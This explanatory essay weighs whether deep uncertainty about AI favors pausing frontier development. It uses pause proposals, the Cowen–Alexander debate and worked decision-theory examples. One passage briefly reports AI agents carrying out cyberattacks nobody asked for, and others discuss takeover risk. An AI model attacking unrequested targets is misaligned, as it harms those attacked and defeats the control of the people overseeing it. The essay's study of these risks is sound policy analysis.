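# Does deep uncertainty about AI favor pausing or proceeding?

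## The question and the two arguments from ignorance

Frontier AI development means building AI systems more capable than any that exist. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do most of it. Since 2023, researchers, executives and politicians have argued over whether these companies should pause, slow down or continue at full speed. Nobody knows how the technology will turn out. It could cure most major diseases, and it could also end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. Many people on both sides accept this uncertainty, and some of them cite it as the reason for their position.

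The argument for stopping is that nobody knows whether people can control AI systems much more capable than today's, and losing control might be permanent, so developers should stop until somebody knows.

The argument for proceeding is that nobody can foresee where a radical new technology leads, so forecasts of disaster are as unreliable as any others. On this view, they give no good reason to stop, and development should continue.

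In 2023 The Free Press printed both arguments on one page. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argued for proceeding with AI, and an editor's note above his essay quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just quit Google. Hinton thought companies shouldn't scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". The editor thought nobody knows who is right.

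The same premise can't establish both a conclusion and its opposite, so at least one of these arguments, and probably both, needs a further assumption that its users tend to leave out. That assumption might be about how bad the worst outcome would be, or whether anyone would learn anything by waiting.

### What people mean by a pause

A pause is a deliberate halt or marked slowdown in frontier AI development that is intended to be temporary. Proceeding means continuing at the pace developers would keep without new restraints. The definition of a pause must be broad because the proposals people call pauses have little in common.

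The best-known call for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). Their complaint was close to the pure argument from ignorance. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (Mila, 2023) quotes the passage about labs racing to build digital minds that "no one – not even their creators" could understand or reliably control. The request was narrow. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) explains that it did not imply a ban on AI research in general or on using products already on the market.

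Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing for a worldwide ban with no end date. A halt that nobody intends to end is permanent and needs a separate defense, because it gives up the benefits of advanced AI, whereas a pause only delays them. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, favors a good deal of restraint but sees a problem with an indefinite halt. Restraint is meant to buy time for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, but shutting down nearly everything may stop that research too.

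Another option is a managed slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that companies take longer over each step so that they can make their models safe and outside evaluators can confirm it. He insists that this does not mean halting training, but it still counts as a pause in the broad sense, because companies would deliberately slow down to gain time, perhaps a year or two. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, lists options ranging from a temporary stop on all capability gains to a legal cap on the risk each company may impose. The same nonprofit has a bigger plan that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Semafor describes that plan as a temporary US–China pause and reports that accelerationists, who want AI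 built faster, have already attacked it for assuming that superintelligence ends in doom.

Some people ask only for the means to pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a July 2026 statement whose signers want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* also supports some preparation "despite substantial uncertainty", partly to reduce the risk that a political backlash leads to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. Someone could agree with all of this and still want to proceed at full speed today.

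It also matters who pauses. Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by one developer from restraint that several developers or countries adopt together. A developer that slows down alone will fall behind if it does so for longer than its lead lasts. An argument for collective restraint may therefore not support restraint by a single developer.

### The dispute in late 2026

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal "made little sense". His objection was practical: what would anyone have done with the extra time? The models of 2023 could barely act in the world or deceive anybody, so studying them for alignment problems was, in his comparison, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now regards current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. Two developments changed his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate AI research itself, and a swarm of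 OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Neither is an appeal to ignorance. Amodei is saying that he learned something. (He also says that coordinated pacing needn't cost developers their commercial advantage, and he runs one of the developers.)

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to hold a similar view. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes him as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and hoping that voluntary slowdowns become common.

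Some of the staff go further. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if that harms its own interests. The sources are anonymous, so the report is decent evidence that both camps exist but doesn't reliably show how big either one is.

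*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals before Congress. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, deals directly with pace, by letting a federal agency limit how fast a company's models gain in capability. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to order a halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. They also mention a poll by their own newsletter, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back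 an AI slowdown. The poll bears on whether a pause could happen, but not on whether it would help.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

"Uncertain" is a loose word, and it's easy to slide from one meaning to another in the middle of an argument.

Decision theorists use the word "risk" for uncertainty in which people know the probabilities. The roll of a fair die is an example, because each face has a one in six chance of coming up. Suppose a friend offers to pay $6 if the die shows a six and nothing otherwise. The expected value of the bet is the average of the outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Here that is one sixth of $6 plus five sixths of nothing, or $1. A person who played many times would average about $1 a throw.

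Now suppose someone has filed down one corner of the die and won't say which. The possible results haven't changed, but their probabilities are now unknown. This is ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. If we know only that the chance of a six is between 0.05 and 0.5, then the bet is worth between 30 cents and $3, and we have no basis for choosing a number within that range.

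Deep uncertainty is messier because people can't agree on the probabilities, the model that produces the outcomes, or how to value those outcomes. For example, a couple deciding whether to move abroad for a job may disagree about how likely the job is to last, what would make their children happy in a new country, and how much living near the grandparents is worth. Either of them can still calculate an expected value, but the other has no reason to accept it.

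Even this leaves something out, because the couple at least know roughly what they're arguing about. The European Environment Agency reviewed a set of case studies in which every activity had gone through some kind of risk assessment. It found that people had neglected the near certainty that factors outside the assessment would turn out to matter. The agency calls this ignorance, and it notes that surprises can also be pleasant, which is partly why scientists do research.

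The AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent in an illustrative case of full-speed development, while Cowen considers every specific scenario pretty unlikely. There is no series of past cases that could settle this disagreement.

### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation with made-up numbers makes it easier to see what each argument needs.

Catastrophe is worth 0, success after a pause is worth 95, and success without a pause is worth 100. The 5-point difference represents the harm from delay, which can be personal. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

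Let p be the chance of catastrophe if developers proceed. We know only that p is between 0.01 and 0.5. A pause multiplies p by a factor r, so the chance of catastrophe after a pause is rp. If r is 0.5, the pause halves the chance of catastrophe, and if r is 1, the pause delays any catastrophe without making it less likely.

Proceeding leads to success with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

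100(1 − p) = 100 − 100p.

Pausing leads to success with probability 1 − rp, and that success is worth 95:

95(1 − rp) = 95 − 95rp.

Subtract the first from the second, and pausing beats proceeding by

**p(100 − 95r) − 5.**

The 5 at the end is the loss from delay, which doesn't depend on p. The rest is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, which grows with p if the pause works. With r = 0.5, the expression becomes 52.5p − 5, which is positive once p exceeds about 0.095. So a pause that halves the danger is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe without it is above roughly one in ten.

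Other values of r move that threshold a long way.

| Factor r | Effect of the pause on the chance of catastrophe | Pausing wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removes it | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | Halves it | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | Cuts it by a tenth | 0.345 |
| 1 | None | Never |
| 1.2 | Raises it by a fifth | Never |

In the last row, the pause backfires by raising the eventual chance of catastrophe. The top row shows that if p is below 0.05, even a pause that removed all the danger would lose more than it gained.

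People who argue about AI risk mostly argue about p, but r can matter just as much and is no better known. Amodei's change of mind is partly about r. In 2023 he saw no way to turn extra time into safety, which puts r near 1, and now he sees one. The AI Futures Project, in that same illustrative case, supposes that regulation could bring the 75 percent down to about 40, which makes r about 0.53. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that the Project's figures depend on how productive safety research is, "one number that nobody knows". In one of Gan's simulations, a developer that does its safety research first ends up with an 8 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, so r is about 0.1. In another, safety research achieves nothing, and a rule that makes labs use older models for their research raises the chance by nearly 17 points, so r is about 1.2. These figures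 rest on judgments rather than measurements, but they show how widely r could vary.

The split among the insiders in Mills's report can be described in terms of r. If researchers can fix the problem given time, r is low and a pause may well be worthwhile. If nobody can fix it, r is close to 1 and a pause only postpones the same gamble. The belief that nobody can fix it supports a permanent halt, if it supports any halt. Comparing a permanent halt with proceeding requires another variable, V, the value of a world that never builds more advanced AI. The halt is better when V is greater than 100 − 100p, which means above 50 at p = 0.5 and above 99 at p = 0.01.

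The length of the pause also matters. If a much longer pause left success worth only 80 and still halved the danger, pausing would be better only if p were above one third.

The original numbers set r at 0.5, but nobody knows p. If p is 0.01, the bottom of the range, pausing loses by about 4.5 points. If p is 0.5, the top, pausing wins by about 21. The threshold of 0.095 falls between the two, so a person who knows only the range can't say which option has the higher expected value. The possible gain from pausing is almost five times the possible loss, but that ratio is a poor argument for pausing because it depends on letting the range run as high as 0.5. If the range stopped at 0.1, a pause could gain at most a quarter of a point.

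## When ignorance cancels out and when it does not

Cowen first published his case for proceeding on his blog in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), which appeared in March 2023, the same month as the pause letter. The post contains two arguments, only one of which is about ignorance.

Cowen argues that most living Americans have known only a safe country without truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring such change. Nobody at the dawn of the printing press foresaw what it would bring, which included the scientific revolution, the wars of religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen would still take the press "in a heartbeat". So when people predict that AI will destroy us, he doesn't want to argue on their terms. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario, including catastrophe,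 is pretty unlikely. He also suspects that the forecasters are biased, because destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together, so people get gloomier the longer they reason about an open future.

Then he takes up an obvious objection: would you board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land? His answer is that nobody gets to stay on the ground. The calm is ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" option, and the only question left is whether we get something for our trouble. With AI he thinks we do, including help against other existential risks and a longer American lead over China. (He isn't against safety work, and has paid for some alignment research through his grant program.)

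### The alien starship

Scott Alexander replied within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that because we have no idea how something will turn out, it will be fine. Alexander couldn't work out the strong version of Cowen's case, so he tried three versions.

Perhaps Cowen means that things almost never kill all of humanity, and that we should keep to this low base rate until someone gives us a strong reason to abandon it. Alexander asks us to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. There is no base rate for that, and none for building AI smarter than humans. People can pick whichever reference class, or group of similar past cases, supports the answer they want. Humanity has survived a hundred major inventions since agriculture, which suggests a risk of about 0 percent. By Alexander's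 count, a more intelligent species has also wiped out and replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk of about 100 percent. The species count is doubtful, since some of these species lived alongside each other for hundreds of thousands of years. The list of inventions is biased, because no one would be alive to compile it if one of them had killed everyone.

Cowen may instead be counting scenarios as equally likely, so that if dying is one of a hundred possible outcomes, the danger is 1 percent. But anyone could then lower the estimated danger from the starship by imagining more harmless scenarios, such as that the aliens are scientists, missionaries, traders, or long dead.

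The last possibility is a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to doctors who said early in the pandemic that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when there was also no evidence that it didn't.

These replies succeed against the positions they describe, and Cowen comes close to holding the second when he puts catastrophe on a par with every other distant possibility. Alexander also fairly asks what probability "distant possibility" stands for; his own estimate was 33 percent. In the running example, where a pause halves the danger, pausing wins by about 12 points at 33 percent and loses by 4.5 at 1 percent, so the decision depends on a probability that Cowen's phrase leaves unstated.

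But Alexander's quotations leave out the plane comparison and the passage on stasis, which come between the line about distant possibilities and the line about taking the plunge. In *Thursday assorted links* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen called the reply a "gross misrepresentation" that ignored his critical point, that "this is all happening anyway", as well as Knightian uncertainty and China. Alexander answered again, and by then they were partly arguing over whether he had misread Cowen's original post, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*.

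Cowen has the stronger argument about stasis, because a pause has uncertain dangers of its own. If p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, pausing is worth 85.5 and proceeding is worth 80. But if the delay also adds about a 6.4 percent chance of some other disaster that AI would have prevented, the advantage of pausing disappears.

This is a forecast, as are Cowen's claims that the good will considerably outweigh the bad and that no deal with China is available. Someone who thinks nobody can predict even the medium-term results of radical technologies should be agnostic about these too. So the stronger half of his case doesn't come from ignorance, and we should judge it as we judge other forecasts. Its record so far is mixed. Cowen wrote that there was little panic about AI in Washington and that reading the doomers' arguments wouldn't change that. By late 2026 Congress had three proposals before it that would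 let the government block dangerous models, but none of them is law, and development did go ahead.

Someone can also accept that stasis is over without wanting to proceed as before. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner agrees that it is over and wants America to beat China, but he says this leaves open how to handle the change. He proposes a crash program on alignment and independent audits of new models. He recalls a German health minister who said in March 2020 that nobody needed to do anything because covid wasn't a worry, and about two days later that nobody needed to do anything because it was inevitable. Aschenbrenner also points out that a year before the essay, Cowen had dismissed forecasts that human-level AI might come soon, on the grounds that nobody could predict such a thing. Those forecasts later looked much better. This is only one miss, but Cowen was reasoning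 the same way then.

Both men have since returned to parts of the dispute, Alexander by writing about China. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that if AI is only as important as electricity, nobody will "win" the race in a lasting way, just as Edison's descendants don't rule the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that most people who discuss a full pause want a mutual one. That answers the worry about a unilateral pause, but not Cowen's doubt that anyone could negotiate a mutual one.

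Cowen now asks why people who worry about AI don't bet on it. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he suggests that they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts, contracts that pay out if the market crashes, and observes that few do. He thinks they could collect because many of the bad scenarios involve visible catastrophe well before everyone dies. That's a fair challenge to people who claim great confidence. But it provides little evidence about p, and it relies on knowing roughly what the bad scenarios look like, which seems inconsistent with radical agnosticism.

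### Ten futures or eleven

Toward the end of his post, Alexander offers his own rule that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "are bloxors greeblic?", you should give it a probability of 50 percent. This is a version of the principle of indifference, according to which we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favor any of them.

It works well for dice, where the six faces are an obvious way to divide things up. For AI there is no obvious way. "AI will end in catastrophe" gets 50 percent under Alexander's rule if we really know nothing. So does "AI will bring abundance", and so does "AI will be a mild disappointment". At most one of these can be true, and the probabilities already add up to 150 percent. To repair this we have to decide which possibilities to count, and that choice does all the work. His complaint about counting scenarios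 applies to his own rule, which counts two. (He doesn't use it to get his 33 percent, which he says comes from thinking about the question a lot.)

In the running example with r = 0.5, here is what indifference recommends under several ways of dividing up the same ignorance.

| What gets equal weight | Average p | Gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe and no catastrophe | 0.5 | 21.3 |
| Ten futures, one of them catastrophic | 0.1 | 0.3 |
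| Eleven futures, one of them catastrophic | 0.091 | −0.2 |
| Every value of p from 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.255 | 8.4 |
| Every order of magnitude of p from 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.6 |
| Every order of magnitude of p from 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.080 | −0.8 |

The facts about AI are the same in every row of the table, yet the decision changes. A person who lists ten futures should pause, but one who thinks of an eleventh, harmless future should proceed. Splitting catastrophe into extinction and loss of control would push the answer back toward pausing. In the last two rows, the step from 1 to 2 percent counts as equal to the step from 10 to 20 percent, which is a natural way to think about rare events. Lowering the bottom of the range from one in a hundred to one in a thousand then flips the decision.

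### Why spreading out p changes nothing

Suppose we do settle on an average for p. If we then face a single choice that we can't revise, being very unsure about p is no further reason either to be careful or to ignore the danger.

When r is 0.5, the gain from pausing is 52.5p − 5. If p is certain to be 0.2, the gain is 5.5. If p is instead equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.39, pausing loses 4.475 in the first case and gains 15.475 in the second, which again averages 5.5. The same is true of any other spread of p that averages 0.2, because the gain is linear in p, so a step up in p adds exactly as much as an equal step down removes. The average already includes the cases where the danger is much worse than we think and the cases where there is none.

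In practice, people who become less sure often shift their average without noticing. Someone who puts p at 0.02 has almost no room below and a lot of room above, so widening that estimate usually raises the average. For someone at 0.95, widening usually lowers it. Both move toward the middle, but where the middle is depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

Not knowing who is right cancels out only under several conditions. One is that both mistakes would be equally bad, which isn't true at the two ends of the original range. If those ends are equally likely, pausing comes out 8.4 ahead on average, though only because the range runs as high as 0.5.

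Another is a dislike of having one's prospects depend on an unknown number. With p at either 0.01 or 0.39, proceeding is worth 99 or 61, while pausing is worth about 94.5 or 76.5. Suppose a cautious person averages the square roots of these values and squares the result, which gives extra weight to the bad case. Proceeding then drops from 80 to 78.9 and pausing only from 85.5 to 85.3, so the gain from pausing grows from 5.5 to 6.4. This kind of caution favors whichever option varies less with p, which is pausing when the pause works and proceeding when the pause backfires, as with r = 1.2.

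The effect of a pause may also vary with the size of the danger. So far r has been 0.5 whatever p is. But maybe alignment is hardest in the worlds where AI is most dangerous, so extra time helps least there. If r is 0.9 when p is 0.39, and 0.1 when p is 0.01, the average of p is still 0.2 and the average of r is still 0.5, but pausing loses by 1.7 points. If the two values of r are swapped, so that a pause helps most where the danger is greatest, pausing wins by 12.7 points. Hardly anyone in this debate says which of these they believe, though it matters more than most of the points they raise.

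Finally, the spread in p matters to a person who can learn more and change course, because she could proceed if p turned out to be 0.01 and pause if it turned out to be 0.39.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

An older version of the hope that ignorance cancels out concerns an action's unforeseeable consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost anything we do has effects like this, and Lenman thought they were a serious problem for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, because the foreseeable effects are a tiny fraction of the total.

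Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these cases don't prevent us from deciding what to do. The bandit had no more reason to fear that the woman's descendants would include a tyrant than to hope that they would include someone who stops one. For every possible effect that counts against sparing her, there is an opposite one that counts in favor, and he has no reason to think either more likely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She thinks a limited form of indifference is reasonable here, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out and the bandit should decide based on what he can foresee.

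Complex cluelessness, by contrast, arises when we have some reasons to think one option will have systematically better long-run effects, other reasons to think the alternative will, and no clear way to weigh them. One of her examples is giving to a charity that prevents malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population is good and serious arguments that it is bad, but they aren't symmetrical, so they don't cancel out.

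A pause has effects of both kinds. It would change which engineers meet and which companies people start, and one of those companies might do something terrible or wonderful in 2050. Proceeding would have the same sort of accidental effects, so we can ignore them.

The effects that people argue about don't cancel out, because each is a reason to favor one side and has no matching story that reverses it. A pause gives alignment researchers more time. Aschenbrenner thought a six-month pause in 2023 would add little useful time, because developers would spend the months preparing a bigger training run for afterward. He also worried that pausing then, when models weren't catastrophically dangerous, would make a later pause harder, since governments and companies may be willing to slow down only once. He thought a pause might be worthwhile at some later "crunch time".

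One way to test whether ignorance cancels out is to add a small bonus to one side. If two options are tied, the bonus should settle the choice, as a free coffee would between two identical flights. Suppose someone can't decide between pausing and proceeding, and then hears that pausing would also save a billion dollars in electricity. She probably still can't decide, which suggests that she never thought the two were equal and that her beliefs are better described by a set of probabilities than by a single one. So it is usually wrong to say that the uncertainty in this debate cancels out, whichever side says it.

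### Turning the question around

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord discuss whether to raise human intelligence and propose a check for status quo bias that also applies here. Someone who believes that either increasing or decreasing some quantity would be bad should explain why the present amount is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

Suppose someone opposes slowing frontier AI development because nobody can foresee the effects. One test of her reasoning is whether she would also oppose a subsidy that doubled the pace, since nobody can foresee the effects of that either. If she opposes both, she needs a reason to think that the pace investors, chip factories and corporate rivalry happen to produce is about right. Accelerationists pass this test easily because they want development to go faster.

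People who want a pause also pass this test, because they think faster is worse and slower is better. But the test can be applied again during the pause, when someone proposes restarting development. If "nobody knows what will happen" was a good enough reason to stop, it will be a good enough reason not to restart, that year and probably every year after, and the pause becomes permanent. To avoid that, its supporters have to say what they expect to learn or fix in the meantime.

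Bostrom and Ord also describe a double version, in which some outside event changes the quantity first. Suppose an earthquake destroys enough chip factories to halve the pace of AI for two years, and people get used to the slower pace. Someone who opposed slowing down before the earthquake, and now opposes reopening the factories, favors whatever pace is current. There can be good reasons for holding both positions, and Bostrom and Ord allow for the costs of the transition. For example, laying off half an industry is expensive even if the industry would have done fine at half the size.

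### Probabilities that nobody trusts

*Wizards and prophets of AI* ranks some well-known writers by how likely they think doom is, from Yudkowsky, who is certain of it, to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who seems to put it under 2 percent. Cowen is on the list without a number. The essay concludes that their central disagreement is about what anyone can know.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks the two camps follow different norms for talking about unprecedented events. Some people report the probability that their own model of AI gives them. Others leave a lot of room for the chance that their whole model is built around the wrong questions, and to them a confident number sounds like a claim to see the future better than any human can. The two camps then end up discussing how much anyone can know instead of discussing AI. Ngo would rather people say something like "I see very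 few plausible ways for us to survive". One listener may translate that into 10 percent and another into 90, but both can ask about the reasons.

He adds that the choice of number often makes little difference to what anyone should do. In the running example, this is true of 10 and 90 percent, which are both above the 9.5 percent threshold, but not of 1 and 10 percent, which fall on either side of it.

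Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to make such estimates. No past event is similar enough to use as a guide, and there is no theory to calculate from, as there is for asteroids. The remaining method is judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on elections and oil prices carries over to an event that has never happened. They want policies that make sense across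 the whole range of estimates, and object to burdensome restrictions that rest on one of them.

The estimates are poor, but how much this matters depends on the threshold for pausing. In the running example, the specialists' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent are both too low to justify the pause, so the eightfold disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If a shorter pause had a downside of only 1 point and still halved the danger, the threshold would fall to about 2 percent, and only the specialists' estimate would justify pausing.

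A person who chooses to proceed because it has the higher expected value, and who thinks a pause would halve the danger, is acting as if p averages less than 9.5 percent, even if she never estimates p. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they aren't maximizing expected value. They hold that a government needs reasons its citizens can accept before it restricts them. That view is respectable, but it places the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, and ignorance alone doesn't justify placing it there.

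Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), relies less on ignorance. It predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. It recommends making society more resilient instead of confining AI to a few companies, which they think could make things worse. In the running example, they suspect r is above 1 for some restrictions.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the biggest disagreement is "paradigmatic". The Project expects AI to begin a loop of self-improvement in the next 2 to 10 years, and to become capable of things that Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations rule out. Amodei's report that AI already speeds up AI research is some evidence that such a loop can start, but not that it would lead to the capabilities the Project expects. Better forecasts of p wouldn't do much to settle this, because the two groups disagree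 about the process that produces p.

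## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown: worst-case, regret and incomplete rules

If nobody can defend a single value of p, we might choose by a rule that uses the whole range of values instead. Several such rules exist, and discussions of them usually start with a bet that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Before someone draws a ball, you choose either red or black, and you win $100 if the ball is that color. Most people choose red. Then the choice changes to either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", for the same prize. Most people now choose "black or yellow", which they know covers 60 of the 90 balls.

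Both choices seem sensible, but no single set of probabilities fits them. Preferring red to black suggests that there are fewer than 30 black balls, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" suggests that there are more than 30, since both of those bets win on yellow. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described how economists and statisticians responded to bets like these. Leonard Savage chose this pattern and stuck with it, even though his own axioms of rational choice rule it out. Ellsberg thought that such people don't expect the worst, but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

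This preference for known odds, called ambiguity aversion, is weaker and less universal than the urn example suggests. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices about dividing money among three assets. One asset paid off with a known chance of one third, and the other two had unknown chances adding up to two thirds. A rule that weights the worst and best cases better explained the choices of about 43 percent of the subjects, and a rule with one fixed set of probabilities better explained those of about 45 percent. On average, people leaned only slightly toward the worst case. We can't learn from small laboratory bets how to decide about AI, but these results make it hard to argue that everyone finds worst-case rules obvious.

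### Worst cases and weighted averages

Maxmin is the simplest rule that fits the common choices. For each option, work out the expected value under every probability you can't rule out and keep the lowest. Then pick the option whose lowest value is highest. In symbols, an option f is worth

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taking the minimum over every P in C,

where C is the set of admissible probabilities and u(f) is the value of the outcome. A bet on red is worth $33 whatever is in the urn, while a bet on black might be worth nothing.

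Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) derives this rule from a list of axioms, two of which distinguish it from other rules. Under uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one, because mixing can hedge. For example, if a coin's bias is unknown, half a bet on heads plus half a bet on tails pays the same however the coin lands. Under certainty-independence, mixing both options with the same guaranteed outcome doesn't change which is better.

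In the running example with r = 0.5, both options do worst at p = 0.5, where pausing is worth 71.25 and proceeding is worth 50, so maxmin favors pausing. Because both worst cases occur at the same p, applying the rule here is the same as setting p to 0.5. Someone who doesn't claim that catastrophe is likely, only that nobody can rule out a 50 percent chance of it, therefore makes the same choice as someone who is sure the chance is 50 percent. If the range for p had stopped at 0.09, maxmin would have favored proceeding.

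A softer version, α-maxmin, gives weight α to the worst case and the rest to the best case:

V(f) = α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value).

The best cases are 94.5 for pausing and 99 for proceeding, so pausing scores higher once α is above about 0.17. While r is fixed, α-maxmin is also equivalent to maximizing expected value, with p set to 0.01 + 0.49α. An α of about 0.17 gives the same threshold as before, p = 0.095.

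Dembo and colleagues point out that choices in their experiment can't separate α from the set of probabilities, and the same is true of choices about AI. Someone with an α of 0.5 whose probabilities range up to 0.5 chooses like someone who follows strict maxmin and whose range stops at 0.255. So when someone supports a pause, we can't tell whether she thinks the danger may be very high or is just very cautious about a moderate danger.

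Ellsberg's own rule averages the best estimate with the worst case, weighting the best estimate by how much confidence it deserves. If your best estimate of p is 0.05, that estimate alone favors proceeding, by 95 to 92.6. But if you give it less than about 90 percent of the weight, the rule favors pausing. This may describe many people who worry about AI, who think disaster is unlikely but don't trust their own judgment on the subject. The result still depends heavily on the 0.5 at the top of the range.

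Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that doesn't fix on the ends of the range. It works out the expected value under each probability π, passes the result through an increasing function φ, and averages using weights μ for how plausible each π is:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected value. If φ flattens out at higher values, bad cases count for more, as in the previous section's calculation with square roots. With p equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5, using square roots makes pausing worth 82.5 and proceeding worth 72.4.

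The rule's advantage is that it separates what a person believes (μ) from how much she minds not knowing (φ), whereas maxmin uses the set C to represent both. Its drawback is that it requires someone who says she can't supply probabilities to supply weights on them. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) says that insisting on precise weights at this second level "borders on incoherence" if you already accept that precise probabilities are arbitrary.

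Finally, minimax regret compares each option with the best one available under the same probabilities:

R(f) = max (best expected value available under P − E_P[u(f)]), taking the maximum over every P in C.

Minimax regret, which Savage suggested in 1951, favors the option with the smallest R, its largest possible shortfall from the better option. With r = 0.5, pausing falls short by at most 4.5 points, when p is 0.01, and proceeding by at most 21.25, when p is 0.5, so this rule also favors pausing.

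### When the pause might backfire

The rules agree so far because we assumed that a pause halves the danger (r = 0.5). We now let r lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.2, so a pause may increase the danger, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

The worst case for pausing is now p = 0.5 and r = 1.2, which makes the chance of catastrophe 0.6 and pausing worth only 38. Proceeding is still worth at least 50, so maxmin now favors proceeding, even though people associate the rule with caution about AI. This holds even if a pause can't increase the danger, as long as r might be above about 0.95, because a pause that only slightly reduces the danger doesn't make up for the 5 points lost to delay.

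α-maxmin proceeds whatever α is, since proceeding has both the better worst case and the better best case. That sounds conclusive, but the rule is comparing numbers from different situations. If p = 0.5 and r = 0.5, pausing is ahead by more than 21 points, and α-maxmin never looks at that comparison.

Minimax regret favors pausing. Pausing falls short by at most 12 points, when p = 0.5 and the pause backfires as badly as it can, while proceeding can still fall short by as much as 21.25. The rule would continue to favor pausing until r could reach about 1.39. If a partial slowdown had proportionate effects, the rule would favor it over a full pause, because going about 64 percent of the way would bring the largest shortfall below 8 points.

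The two options have almost the same expected value. At the midpoints, where p is 0.255 and r is 0.85, pausing is worth 74.4 and proceeding 74.5. They are almost as close under the smooth rule. If the four combinations of extreme values are equally likely and φ is the square root, pausing is worth 72.3 and proceeding 72.4. A more cautious φ, such as −1/x, gives 65.0 for pausing and 66.4 for proceeding, so in this example more caution about ambiguity strengthens the case for proceeding.

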